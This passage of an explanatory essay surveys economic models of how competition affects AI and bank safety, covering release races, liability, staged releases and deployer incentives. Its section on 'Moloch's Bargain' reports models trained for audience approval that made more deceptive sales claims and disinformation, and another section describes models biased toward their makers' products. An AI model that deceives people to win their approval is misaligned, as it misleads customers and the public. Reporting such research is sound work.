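The effect is modest, though. Going from no correlation to perfect correlation raises the gain by a quarter in this example, and by only about 2 percent if the products have a 2 percent chance of being unsafe. Raising the first mover's share from 60 to 75 percent makes the gain two and a half times as large. Similarity between models is therefore probably a weaker cause of early release than anything that locks in customers. But researchers have found considerable similarity, which makes a backup less useful and may also bring both products to market sooner.

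### When each supplier waits for the other

A supplier can also learn about its own product's safety from a rival's release, without releasing the product itself. Suppose it has run a test that catches half of unsafe products, and found nothing. With λ at 0.2 and ρ at 0.5, it should estimate an 11 percent chance that its product is unsafe. That estimate falls to about 5 percent if the rival's product proves safe in real use and rises to 43 percent if it proves unsafe.

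This information can be valuable enough to make both suppliers too slow. Take two products so similar that they are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 25 percent risk, a test that catches three quarters of unsafe products, and a first mover that keeps only 55 percent of the market. Liability is still 4.5. The model's formulas give these payoffs:

- If both release early, each gets 0.19.
- If both wait, each gets 0.13.
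- If only one releases early, it gets 0.04 and the one that waited gets 0.34.

Each supplier would like the other to take the risk, and each does better by waiting, whatever the other does. So both wait and get 0.13 instead of 0.19.

In this example, such a delay is bad for society too if the liability is set by the formula above, because the tests miss too much. If the products are unsafe, there is a 44 percent chance that at least one supplier's test will fail to show it, in which case harm will follow in the second period. Early release would have shown whether the products were safe and, in the three cases out of four where they were, given customers a safe product sooner.

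Suppliers can also delay release when the risks are independent, meaning that they learn nothing about their own product from a rival's release. If the first-mover advantage is small and the rival's product is probably unsafe, a supplier may wait for it to fail and then take the whole market.

### From racing to holding back

Choi and colleagues then allow both the test and the correlation to be imperfect. To simplify the analysis, they set liability equal to one period's profit, weight the periods equally, and consider only products that are more likely to be unsafe than safe. They also assume that if two outcomes are stable, the suppliers settle on the one that is better for both of them.

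If the first mover keeps 75 percent of the market, a race to the bottom can occur when the risk is between 50 and 60 percent. Between 60 and about 73 percent, there can instead be too little early release. Above 73 percent, competition makes no difference, because the suppliers would not release early even if they coordinated. Whether either problem actually occurs in its range depends on the quality of the tests and the correlation.

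The percentages are high because liability is so low in this version, and they shouldn't be applied to real products. In the earlier example, with a liability of 4.5, a race occurred at a risk of 20 percent. The order in which suppliers' preferences change is the useful result. As the risk rises, a larger market share stops being worth the gamble, and suppliers begin to prefer that someone else take it.

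No distortion means that competing suppliers do what would maximise their joint profit. That outcome can still be unsafe, because suppliers that pay for too little of the harm may choose an early release that is bad for everybody else.

### Why better tests may not delay a release

Better tests make waiting more attractive, which could end the race. The table below uses the earlier example, with λ at 0.2, ρ at 0.5 and a first mover that keeps 60 percent of the market, and varies only the quality of the test.

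| Unsafe products the test catches | Each supplier's payoff if both wait | Each supplier's payoff if both release early | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.39 | Both release early, which is best for them jointly |
| 95% | 0.40 | 0.39 | Both release early, although waiting would be better |
| 100% | 0.44 | 0.39 | They release early only if each expects the other to |

Improving the test from 90 to 95 percent creates a race to the bottom, even though both suppliers still release early, as they did before. Waiting has become the better option for them jointly, and competition now stops them from taking it. The better test causes no additional harm here, but it brings no benefit either.

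A perfect test makes waiting attractive enough that the suppliers can settle on it, though the fear of missing out may still prevent this. If the first mover kept 75 percent, even a perfect test would not be enough. A government that pays for better safety tests may therefore not change release dates until the tests are very good or it also reduces the advantage of being first.

### When should society adopt a risky technology?

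*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies the timing of adoption without competition between suppliers. In its model, an economy can adopt a new technology one sector at a time. The technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, and if it does, some of the sectors that adopted it cannot go back. As time passes without a disaster, society grows more confident that none is coming, so the best policy is to start slowly and speed up later.

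In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the initial chance of disaster is 20 percent and half of the sectors that adopt the technology can't reverse the decision. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent. A faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly at first because it would also do more damage if misused. Firms in this model adopt too early because they count only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman leave the effects of market structure to later research, and modelling two competing suppliers is one way to study them.

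Their long delays depend on the assumption that society learns about the danger just as fast when nobody uses the technology as when everybody does. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) questions this because some harms appear only in real use. Researchers can check in a laboratory whether a chatbot gives pupils wrong answers, but not whether pupils across a whole school system lose their motivation to study once everyone has one.

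If adoption is reversible and people learn only from real use, it can make sense to adopt a technology that one expects to do more harm than good at first. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 40 percent chance of also doing harm of 3 in each. The first period's expected value is 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2. By the end of that period, society knows whether the technology is harmful and can stop using it if it is. The second period's expected value is therefore 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, which outweighs the expected loss in the first, so adoption is worthwhile.

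Gans finds that if adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn about a technology should lead an optimist to adopt it more slowly, to avoid getting stuck with it if it proves harmful. The same chance may give a pessimist, who would otherwise not adopt it at all, a reason to try it on a small scale.

In the model by Choi and colleagues, a supplier can learn in both ways, by testing privately or by releasing the product. The model is close to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption when the test is perfect and closer to Gans's when it is poor. So the disagreement about whether AI should come out sooner or later is largely about how much tests can reveal before release. They can probably reveal a lot about whether an AI model invents account balances, but they reveal much less about how millions of people will come to use it.

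### Optimistic suppliers and partial releases

The liability formula assumes that the supplier and society agree on the risk. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a single developer that is more optimistic than society. In their model, liability gives the right result only when the developer and society hold the same beliefs, because an optimistic developer expects to pay less in damages.

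In the earlier example, with a perfect test and a liability of 4.5, the single supplier waits if it believes the risk is 20 percent. If it believes the risk is 15 percent, it releases at once, because early release has an expected first-period profit of 0.85 − 0.675 = 0.175. A small underestimate of the risk can therefore lead the supplier to release too early even when the liability is set correctly. A regulator could charge optimistic suppliers more, but it can't observe their beliefs, and they would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

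Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour approval in two stages. A regulator first either allows a full release or requires a trial with a limited number of users, then uses the results to approve or withdraw the product. They give Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, as an example of a developer voluntarily running such a trial.

In Choi and colleagues' model, suppliers either sell to the whole market or test in private, with no option of a limited release. A limited release might reveal harms that a private test misses while exposing fewer people to them than a full release would. It could also reduce the pressure to release first if trial users gave a supplier some of the data it would get by being first. But suppliers could then race to sign up the most valuable customers as trial users.

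*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) studies another kind of staged release, in which a lab gives people who defend computer systems access to a new model before attackers can get it. Defenders need the head start because they have to build and test a repair for a flaw, while attackers only have to exploit it. Giving defenders early access was the lab's best choice in 80 to 95 percent of the simulated cases. But the simulated game has only one lab, so no rival can release a similar model to everyone during the head start.

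### What the two-supplier model leaves out

In Choi and colleagues' main model, two suppliers share customers but don't cut prices to win them. In a variant where competition slightly reduces profits, both suppliers become less eager to release early. In some cases a race still becomes more likely, because the lower profits weaken the suppliers' joint reason to release early more than they weaken each supplier's wish to get ahead. In other cases, fear of missing out can cause a race under a narrower range of conditions.

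The model also has only two suppliers, and adding a third could encourage or discourage early release. A supplier that releases early along with all the others would then bear a third of the first period's expected loss instead of half, which favors early release. But its gain from not being late depends on how three suppliers would divide the market, which k doesn't determine.

Another assumption is that a supplier can withdraw an unsafe product before it does any more harm. This is realistic for a model that runs on the supplier's own computers, but not for one that people can download and keep. If the single supplier in the example could not withdraw its product and had to pay for the harm in both periods, early release would be worth −0.2 instead of 0.7, giving the supplier a much stronger reason to wait. If nobody could make it pay for the later harm, it would not have this added reason,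 and society would bear that harm.

Choi and colleagues' most important assumption for catastrophic risks is that harm grows in proportion to market share. Two unsafe products with half the market each do as much harm as one with the whole market. They therefore find that one early release is never better for society than two, because the second release adds no expected harm in the first period and shows whether a second product is safe.

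That is a reasonable approximation for wrong answers to customers, but not for a model that helps someone build a weapon, because even a product with a small market share could do that harm. In the example, the chance that at least one of two products is unsafe is 28 percent, versus 20 percent for one. If a single unsafe release did the full harm whatever its market share, the expected harm from two early releases would be 1.4 times that from one, and letting one supplier go first could be the safer way to learn.

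## Do customers reward the safer supplier?

The best reason to expect competition to improve safety is that customers prefer safer products, a preference that the models of races and early releases mostly leave out. A bank that can choose between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google should pay more for the model that makes fewer costly mistakes, which gives all three a reason to test more.

Customers reward a safer supplier only if they can tell it is safer and would bear the harm themselves. Suppose extra tests would cost a supplier $2 million and save a bank $5 million in expected losses. If the bank can tell that the supplier has run the tests and that they work, it will pay up to $5 million more for the model, so the supplier runs them. If the bank can't tell, it pays the same either way, and the supplier saves $2 million by skipping them. If the losses would fall on other people, the bank has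 no financial reason to pay for the tests, even if it knows they work.

Some AI harms meet these conditions much better than others:

| Harm | Can the deployer observe the risk before buying? | Who bears most of the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's chatbot invents account balances | Mostly, by testing it | The bank and its customers |
| A hiring model wrongly rejects some applicants | Only with a careful study | The applicants |
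| A model helps a criminal break into another company | Rarely | The other company |

The first condition often fails even in banking, since most firms in the British survey relied on suppliers' assurances about the AI they bought. Most other deployers probably know even less about the AI they buy.

### When deployers pay for accidents

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which both conditions hold for deployers. One supplier sells a model to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency loses some of its reputation or pays a fine. The supplier bears neither loss directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

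The supplier first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each deployer separately. Each deployer can add safety training of its own before they all compete for customers. A deployer's cost per sale is

a + b ÷ S^β

Here S is the total number of safety training examples behind its product. The term a is the cost that remains however much training there is, b is the cost of accidents that training can reduce, and β is how quickly training reduces them.

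A deployer adds examples until the next one costs as much as it saves. If an example costs λ, and A is the rise in the deployer's profit when its cost per sale falls by one unit, this happens when

βbA ÷ S^(1 + β) = λ

A larger A therefore means more training. Competition makes A larger for a single deployer than for the industry as a whole, because a deployer with lower costs takes sales from its rivals. The deployer gains from those sales, but they largely cancel out across the industry.

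With five deployers whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), A is about 2.3 times as large for one deployer as for the industry. If β is 1, each deployer's product has about 1.5 times as much safety training as would maximise the industry's profit. The wish to take business from rivals makes deployers safer in this model, because accidents raise their own costs, whereas in the race models it made developers cut safety.

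However, adding deployers doesn't necessarily make AI safer. In the same example, going from two deployers to five reduces the safety training behind each product by 17 percent, and going to ten reduces it by a third. Each deployer sells less, so it saves less by lowering its cost per sale. The total training behind each product can rise again with many deployers, because the supplier's training benefits all of them at once, which gives the supplier more reason to invest.

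The industry's profit is also a low standard for safety, and by that standard the five deployers appear to provide too much of it. If customers' gains from cheaper products count too, the deployers invest about 3 percent too little. If accidents also do customers uncompensated harm equal to the avoidable cost that deployers bear, the products have only about 72 percent of the best amount of training, and the second condition holds only in part.

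### Why the supplier may do too little

The supplier can underinvest in safety training because it has to share the benefits with deployers. Suppose it charges a flat subscription and negotiates half of the gains. Suppose also that its training is less relevant to each deployer's work than the deployer's own, so that 10,000 of the supplier's examples are worth only 100 of the deployer's. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the supplier does about a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's profit.

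Together, the deployers would be willing to pay the supplier for more safety training, but each negotiates alone and would rather benefit from training that the others paid for. As long as the deployers do some training themselves, they make up for what the supplier leaves out. The products end up equally safe, but at a higher cost, because every deployer repeats work that the supplier could have done once.

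Tsoy also sketches a version with several suppliers, in which deployers can threaten to leave and so pay lower fees. The amount of safety training stays the same, because a rival supplier changes how a deployer and its supplier divide the gains from a safer model but not the size of those gains. Safety in Tsoy's model therefore depends on competition between deployers and hardly at all on competition between suppliers.

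Tsoy limits that result to ordinary accidents, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, which more training reduces at a predictable rate, and excludes catastrophes. A catastrophe would cost far more than a travel agency could lose in bookings, so the agency's wish to avoid accidents would be a poor guide to how much prevention is worthwhile.

### How a weak safety rule can make products less safe

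In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never reduces safety training, although a very strict one could drive companies out of the market. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) reach a different result in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, which models one supplier and one deployer that share the revenue from a product.

In the simplest example, customers pay an amount equal to the product's final safety level. The supplier raises safety from zero to some level, at a cost equal to that level squared. The deployer can then raise it further, at a cost equal to the square of the increase. If the two companies split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

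Now suppose a regulator requires the deployer's product to reach a safety level of at least 0.4. The supplier can stop investing in safety, because the deployer has to reach 0.4 by itself. The deployer still makes a profit of 0.04, so it stays in the market. The supplier gets revenue of 0.2 at no cost, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before, so it stops investing and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

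If the companies split the revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum backfires whenever both companies get a share of the revenue and the rule applies only to the deployer.

Rules for both companies can work much better. If the supplier must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the deployer a level of 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than it did without any rule. Without a rule, both do too little safety work because each pays the full cost of its own work but gets only half of the revenue from it. With rules for both, each company also benefits from the extra work required of the other.

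Tsoy attributes the difference between the two models to Laufer and colleagues simplifying costs and not directly modelling competition and bargaining. An especially important difference is how deployers respond to a careless supplier. In Laufer and colleagues' example, a deployer without a rule adds 0.25 whatever the supplier has done. A supplier that did nothing would have a product at 0.25 and earn little revenue, so it has a reason to contribute. The rule removes that reason by making the deployer fill the gap. In Tsoy's model, deployers fill the gap even without a rule, so a minimum below the level they would choose changes nothing.

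The timing of the negotiations also matters. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on how to split the revenue before they invest. In Tsoy's model, the supplier negotiates its fee after it invests, so if it skimps on safety, deployers pay it less because they expect to spend more on safety themselves.

Which model fits better probably depends on the harm. A travel agency can check its chatbot's answers about refunds even if the supplier has not, but it can't easily find and remove a hidden flaw in an AI system it rents. Rules for the agency therefore could not replace the supplier's work on such flaws.

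### Choosing between misaligned models

Customers may benefit from competition even if no supplier shares their interests. A model is *misaligned* with a user if it, or the company behind it, pursues different aims from the user's. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) show that a user who can choose between models that are misaligned in different ways may do about as well as one with a perfectly aligned model.

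The condition is that some weighted average of the suppliers' interests comes close to the user's, so that their biases roughly cancel out. For N suppliers, this means that for every action a that the user could take, and every state of the world y,

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_N U_N(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

The user's utility, u, measures how good the outcome is for the user on a scale from 0 to 1, and U₁ to U_N are the suppliers' utilities on the same scale. The weights w can't be negative and add up to 1, c is any constant, and ε is the largest remaining error. In equilibrium, the user's utility is then at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned model would provide.

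Suppose a doctor chooses between drugs A and B. Drug A is worth 6 to half of patients and 4 to the rest. Drug B is worth 4 to the first group and 6 to the second. The doctor can't tell the groups apart, but two AI models can. The maker of drug A owns one model. The company cares about patients, but also gains 3 when the doctor prescribes A and loses 3 when the doctor prescribes B. The maker of drug B owns the other model and has the opposite bias.

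If either company had the market to itself, its model would recommend its own drug to everyone. Patients would get 5 on average, no better than if the doctor guessed. With two models, the doctor can try both and keep the more useful one. If A's model always recommends A, B's maker values the result at 5 − 3 = 2. If B's maker offered an honest model, the doctor would choose it and prescribe both drugs equally often, raising that value to 6.

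The average of the two companies' interests equals the patients' interest, so ε is zero. At least one company would therefore gain by offering an honest model whenever patients get less than 6, so the competition can settle only when patients get the full 6.

This works only if the biases differ. If both companies also profited from unnecessary prescriptions, averaging their interests would not remove that bias. Similarly, if every AI supplier earns more when users spend longer talking to its model, users can't avoid the resulting bias by switching suppliers.

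Even opposite biases don't help unless the suppliers respond to each other. In an example from Collina and colleagues, a judge consults a prosecutor's model and a defence lawyer's model. Two thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge gets 2 points for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. If each side chooses its best strategy as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor's model reveals nothing and the defence lawyer's model gets half of the guilty defendants acquitted. The judge then averages 5/3 points, the same as from convicting everyone. If the two sides take account of each other, the judge learns the truth and gets 2 points.

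### Do suppliers' biases cancel out?

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of models could match people's preferences better than any single model. In one test, GPT-4.1-mini judged 1,000 ethical scenarios under an original prompt, which stood in for the user, and under 100 reworded prompts, which stood in for misaligned models. In another, they compared film ratings generated with 100 versions of a prompt to real viewers' average ratings. The best weighted mix had about 52 percent less error for ethics, and more than 70 percent less for films, than the best single version.

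The weights mattered, since a simple average did worse than the best single version on films. The guarantee requires only that suitable weights exist, not that users know them. But the 100 versions were reworded prompts, not products of 100 companies with their own commercial interests. In a third test, which used survey answers from real people and nine language models, a mix could again match a person's opinions better than any single model.

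The researchers also simulated the competition itself, using payoff tables for up to six suppliers. The user always did at least as well as the theory predicted, and usually gained a lot when a second supplier joined the first. The simulations didn't include language models competing for customers, so they test the theory's logic more than its realism.

The condition can hold if every supplier aims at the user's interests but makes its own random errors. These errors average out slowly as suppliers are added. With ten possible actions and ten states of the world, Collina and colleagues' formula requires 415 suppliers to guarantee, with 95 percent probability, that a simple average of their utilities comes within 0.1 of the user's utility for every combination of action and state. The errors must also be independent, but today's models share many mistakes. Opposing commercial interests, as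 in the drug example, are a more promising source of balance than random errors.

The guarantee still depends on the user being able to tell how safely each model behaves, because otherwise they can't choose the best one. It also covers only the user's interests. If the user wants something that harms other people, competition to please the user will not protect those people.

### One model for many users

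*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to users who want different things. If suppliers can personalise their models and a similar condition holds, every user does nearly as well as they would with a perfectly aligned supplier that knows only what all the relevant suppliers know. Personalisation helps because a supplier can win over a badly served user without changing what it offers anyone else.

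If every user gets the same model, competition can leave them all with a useless one. Suppose one supplier wants Anna to be well informed but cares more about keeping Ben uninformed, while its rival wants the reverse. Neither supplier can inform one person without informing the other, so both offer useless models. Neither supplier gains by changing its model, even though an honest model would make both Anna and Ben better off.

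The result favours chatbots that remember their users over models that treat everyone alike. But the theory assumes that users can freely choose the best supplier, and personalisation makes it harder for users to leave a supplier, as Choi and colleagues pointed out about AI agents.

Collina and colleagues also identify a stronger condition under which a single model can serve everyone well, which is that each relevant supplier's interests are a weighted combination of its users' interests. This works if, for example, suppliers can reveal everything they know. In a test on survey data, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the suppliers, the errors were about 40 percent larger under this condition than under the one for personalised models.

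### Models trained to win customers

If customers can't check what a model tells them, competing for their approval can reward deception. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about the news. Each model wrote two versions of a message, and 20 readers simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the more popular version. A second method also trained the model to predict the readers' comments.

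They tested the trained models on new products, candidates and news stories, and used GPT-4o to check the output for false or harmful content. The table gives the results for the second method. "Deceptive" means that a sales pitch misrepresented the product or, in the other two tasks, that the text contained disinformation.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
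|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also became more common in both models.

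The paper's abstract reports a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation on social media. That figure is for Qwen, whose rate of disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, so more than 95 percent of its posts still passed the check. On the same task, Llama's disinformation fell while its posts became more popular. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but won only slightly more customers. Training for approval therefore often increased deception, but deception did not always explain the gains in approval.

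Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch to the untrained one's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. El and Zou didn't test whether these people would have changed their minds after learning which claims were false.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the number of suppliers, because it didn't compare a market with many rivals to one with few, and a monopolist that trained its model to sell more would face the same incentive. But it shows what can happen when both conditions fail. The readers saw only the messages, so they couldn't punish a false claim. And a company that buys such a model to write its advertisements gains from the extra sales, while its customers bear most of the harm. El and Zou also note that the public usually bears such harm unless a court holds the company liable.

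### Faster patches and lenient inspections

Evidence from two other markets suggests how much the conditions matter. Several software companies' products often contain the same security flaw. *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compares how quickly companies patched flaws, according to how many companies each flaw affected. Companies released patches faster when more of their direct rivals had the same flaw.

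Both conditions hold fairly well here. Once one company has released a patch, the other companies' customers can see that they are still waiting for one, and their own computers are at risk. Companies also responded faster when the flaw affected more companies in other markets, probably because attackers can learn from the first patch where to look, which puts pressure on every other affected company, whether or not it competes with the one that released the patch.

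The same could happen with AI models, which often share weaknesses. If a published trick gets past the safeguards of four suppliers' models and three of them fix it within a week, deployers will want to know why the fourth hasn't. But the study measured how fast companies repaired known flaws, not how many flaws they released. A company could respond quickly to every public complaint and still test too little before release. Rushing out fixes is also risky, as CrowdStrike's faulty update showed.

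Competition made vehicle emissions tests more lenient in New York State. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages there. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a higher share of vehicles, and were more likely to lose the customers whose vehicles they failed. The state limited what garages could charge for a test, so leniency was one of the few ways to attract customers.

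Car owners wanted to pass the test and could easily see whether they had, but most of the harm from a dirty exhaust fell on other people. Letting owners choose their garage therefore rewarded lenient testing. The study is observational, and areas with many garages may differ in other ways, but garages lost customers after failing their cars, which fits the explanation that they were competing on leniency.

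The closest parallel in AI is an outside evaluator that the supplier chooses and pays. A supplier that wants a clean report has a reason to hire the most lenient evaluator, just as a car owner has a reason to find a lenient garage.

The same pressure can weaken a model's safeguards. A company that wants to send misleading advertisements will prefer a model that writes them, so a stricter supplier loses the sale. Publishing how often each model refuses such requests would help careful deployers avoid permissive models, but it would also help less careful deployers find them.

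## Why do economists disagree about competition between banks?

Economists have argued about competition and safety in banking for much longer than in AI. Like AI suppliers, banks compete for customers who find it hard to judge how much risk a company is taking, and a failure can hurt many other people. If a bank collapses, banks that lent it money lose some of it, and businesses that relied on it for loans may close. *Competition and Financial Stability* (Allen and Gale, 2003) cites an estimate that 24 banking crises between 1977 and 2000 cost governments an average of 16 percent of a year's national output.

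Officials disagree too. The economist Xavier Vives writes in Project Syndicate that central bankers tend to fear too much competition between banks, while competition authorities tend to think that more is better, and he says both can't be right.

### Why a profitable bank has more to lose

The argument that competition makes banks riskier often starts with deposit insurance. If an American bank fails, a government fund repays its depositors up to a limit, so most of them have little reason to check what the bank does with their money. The bank's owners keep the profit if risky loans pay off, but the fund bears much of the loss if they go bad. Economists call this *moral hazard*, meaning that people take more risk when others bear part of the loss.

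American deposit insurance dates from the 1930s, but major problems appeared only in the early 1980s. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, attributes the delay to *franchise value*, the future profit a company loses if it fails or the authorities close it. For banks, this is also called charter value, after the charter, or licence, a bank needs to operate. For decades, regulations had limited who could open a bank and how much interest it could pay on deposits, so a charter was worth protecting. Keeley hypothesised that growing competition made charters less valuable, which led banks to make riskier investments and hold less *capital*, the owners' money that absorbs losses first. He tested this hypothesis on large American banks.

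*Sources of Bank Charter Values* points out that a bank's franchise value depends on its efficiency as well as on a lack of rivals, so a well-run bank can have more to lose than a badly run one that faces the same competition.

### When does a bank gamble?

Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, turned this idea into an exact condition. In their model, a bank can use its deposits to make prudent loans or to gamble. The gamble has a lower average return, but it pays the bank more if it succeeds. If it fails, the regulator closes the bank. A bank gambles when the immediate gain is larger than the franchise value it expects to lose:

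π_G − π_P > (1 − θ)δV

- π_G and π_P are the bank's expected profits this year from gambling and from prudent loans.
- θ is the probability that the gamble succeeds.
- δ is what a dollar of next year's profit is worth to the bank today.
- V is the value of all the profits of a bank that stays prudent, π_P ÷ (1 − δ).

Suppose a bank has $100 of deposits and no capital. It can make prudent loans, which return $108, or gamble. The gamble returns $114 nine times out of ten and $40 otherwise, or $106.60 on average. The bank values a dollar of next year's profit at 90 cents. The table compares a bank that pays 2 percent interest on deposits with one that competition forces to pay 6 percent.

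| | Weak competition | Strong competition |
|---|---|---|
| Interest paid to depositors | $2 | $6 |
| Profit from prudent loans | $6 | $2 |
| Expected profit from gambling | $10.80 | $7.20 |
| Immediate gain from gambling | $4.80 | $5.20 |
| Future profit at stake (δV) | $54 | $18 |
| Expected loss of future profit | $5.40 | $1.80 |
| The bank's choice | Prudent loans | Gamble |

Competition barely changes the immediate gain from gambling, but it cuts the future profit at stake by two thirds. The bank starts to gamble when the deposit rate rises above 2.6 percent.

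The gamble returns $1.40 less than prudent loans on average, and it attracts the bank only because someone else pays when it fails. If the gamble fails at a deposit rate of 2 percent, the bank has $40 and owes $102, so the insurance fund has to pay the remaining $62. Hellmann and colleagues report that their main results also hold without deposit insurance.

The more a bank values future profit, the less likely it is to gamble. The bank facing strong competition would choose prudent loans if it valued a dollar of next year's profit at more than about 96 cents today. But if competition pushes the deposit rate up towards the return on prudent loans, the profit on those loans shrinks towards zero. Once the two rates are close enough, any bank that values next year's profit even slightly less than this year's will gamble.

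Competition can also weaken a bank without any change in its loans. Vives (2010) describes how a depositor who expects others to withdraw has a reason to withdraw first. A bank whose profits have been thinned by competition has less to reassure depositors with, so it could suffer a run after a rumour that would not bring down a more profitable bank.

### Lower loan rates and safer borrowers

In *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, Boyd and de Nicoló (2005) object that this theory leaves out competition to make loans. When banks compete for borrowers, they charge less interest. Borrowers then keep more of the profit from a successful project, which gives them more reason to avoid bankruptcy.

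Suppose a business borrows $100. It can choose a safe project that brings in $114, or a risky one that brings in $115.50 four times out of five and $95 otherwise. If the risky project fails, the bank takes the $95 and the business gets nothing.

- At a loan rate of 5 percent, the business earns $9 from the safe project and $8.40 on average from the risky one, so it chooses the safe one.
- At 12 percent, it earns $2 from the safe project and $2.80 on average from the risky one, so it chooses the risky one.

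A bank with few rivals may charge 12 percent even if it foresees that the business will then choose the risky project. At that rate, the bank gets back an average of $108.60 for every $100 it lends. The highest rate that wouldn't lead the business to choose the risky project is 8 percent, which brings back $108. If all the bank's borrowers choose risky projects and those projects fail together, the bank has $95 for every $100 it lent and can't repay its depositors.

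In Boyd and de Nicoló's model, competition for deposits still encourages risk, but according to Allen and Gale's account, lower loan rates reduce risk by more, so competition makes banks safer. *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited* (De Nicolo and Boyd, 2003), an earlier version of the paper, argues that the older theory had led regulators and central bankers to respond to unstable banks by encouraging mergers that reduced competition.

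The two theories differ mainly in whether the bank chooses the risk, as in the gambling model, or the borrower does, as in Boyd and de Nicoló's. *Loan Market Competition and Bank Risk-Taking* lets both choose, and competition again makes banks riskier. As its existing borrowers become safer, a bank switches to riskier lending, and it more than offsets the added safety because lower loan rates have also reduced its franchise value. Boyd and de Nicoló's result is therefore most convincing for banks that can't easily change the kind of borrower they lend to.

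### Why the first few rivals may help and later ones harm

Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) modeled competition as making borrowers safer while also reducing bank profits. In Boyd and de Nicoló's model, a bank's loans either all succeed or all fail, so interest from good loans never covers losses on bad ones. In practice, some borrowers default while others keep paying. A lower loan rate then reduces defaults but also leaves the bank with less income to cover the losses.

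The next table shows how this can work. The bank lends $100 of deposits and owes depositors $102. A borrower who defaults repays half the loan and no interest.

| Loan rate | Average share of borrowers who default | Share of defaults the bank can survive | Chance that the bank fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 5% | 16% | 4.5% |
| 8% | 2% | 10% | 1.9% |
| 4% | 1% | 4% | 5.2% |

The default rates in the second column are made up for the example. The last column comes from a standard formula for loans that share one source of risk, such as a recession, with the correlation set to 0.2.

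When the loan rate falls from 12 to 8 percent, the bank becomes safer because far fewer borrowers default. When it falls to 4 percent, defaults fall again, but the bank earns so little interest that even a moderately bad year can ruin it. Martinez-Miera and Repullo found that as the number of banks grows, the chance that a bank fails can likewise fall at first and then rise.

Both sides could therefore be right about different markets. A country with two banks might be safer with a third, while one with fifty might be safer with fewer. The U shape doesn't imply that the same number of banks is safest everywhere, because that number depends on how strongly borrowers respond to loan rates and how often they default together.

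### More models, more answers

Allen and Gale compare several other models and conclude that the relationship between competition and stability is too complex for a single rule. In one of their own models, banks compete for a limited supply of deposits. As the number of banks grows, profit margins shrink towards zero and banks choose ever riskier investments. A regulator that cares about the total gains to banks and depositors may then want to allow only a few banks. They caution that this result should be taken "with a grain of salt" because the model is so simple.

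In a model by Perotti and Suarez, which Allen and Gale describe, two rival banks instead have a reason to be prudent. If one fails, the survivor temporarily has the market to itself, so each bank gains by outlasting the other.

The size of that incentive depends on whether the two banks would fail together. In the gambling example, the bank facing strong competition gains $5.20 by gambling and expects to lose $1.80. Suppose its only rival is gambling this year, and both gambles would fail in the same circumstances. The bank then has a 10 percent chance of being the sole survivor if it stays prudent and no chance if it gambles. It stays prudent if being the sole survivor is worth at least $34 (0.1 × 34 = 5.20 − 1.80). If the gambles were independent, the bank would still have a 9 percent chance of outlasting its rival if it gambled. Staying prudent would add only 1 percentage point, so being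 the sole survivor would have to be worth at least $340.

Shared risk can therefore make a bank more careful, but Choi and colleagues found that it made early release of AI products more tempting. The effects differ because a bank benefits when its rival fails, whereas an AI supplier gains most from being first when its rival's product is safe.

Competition for market share can also encourage a bank to gamble even when it is in no danger of failing. If doubling its share would more than double its profit, a bank may accept an even chance of gaining or losing customers. Allen and Gale find that this incentive depends on what happens to a bank that loses all its customers. If it can recover, banks with small shares take risks and banks with large shares avoid them. If it has to close permanently and market shares change only gradually, the incentive disappears.

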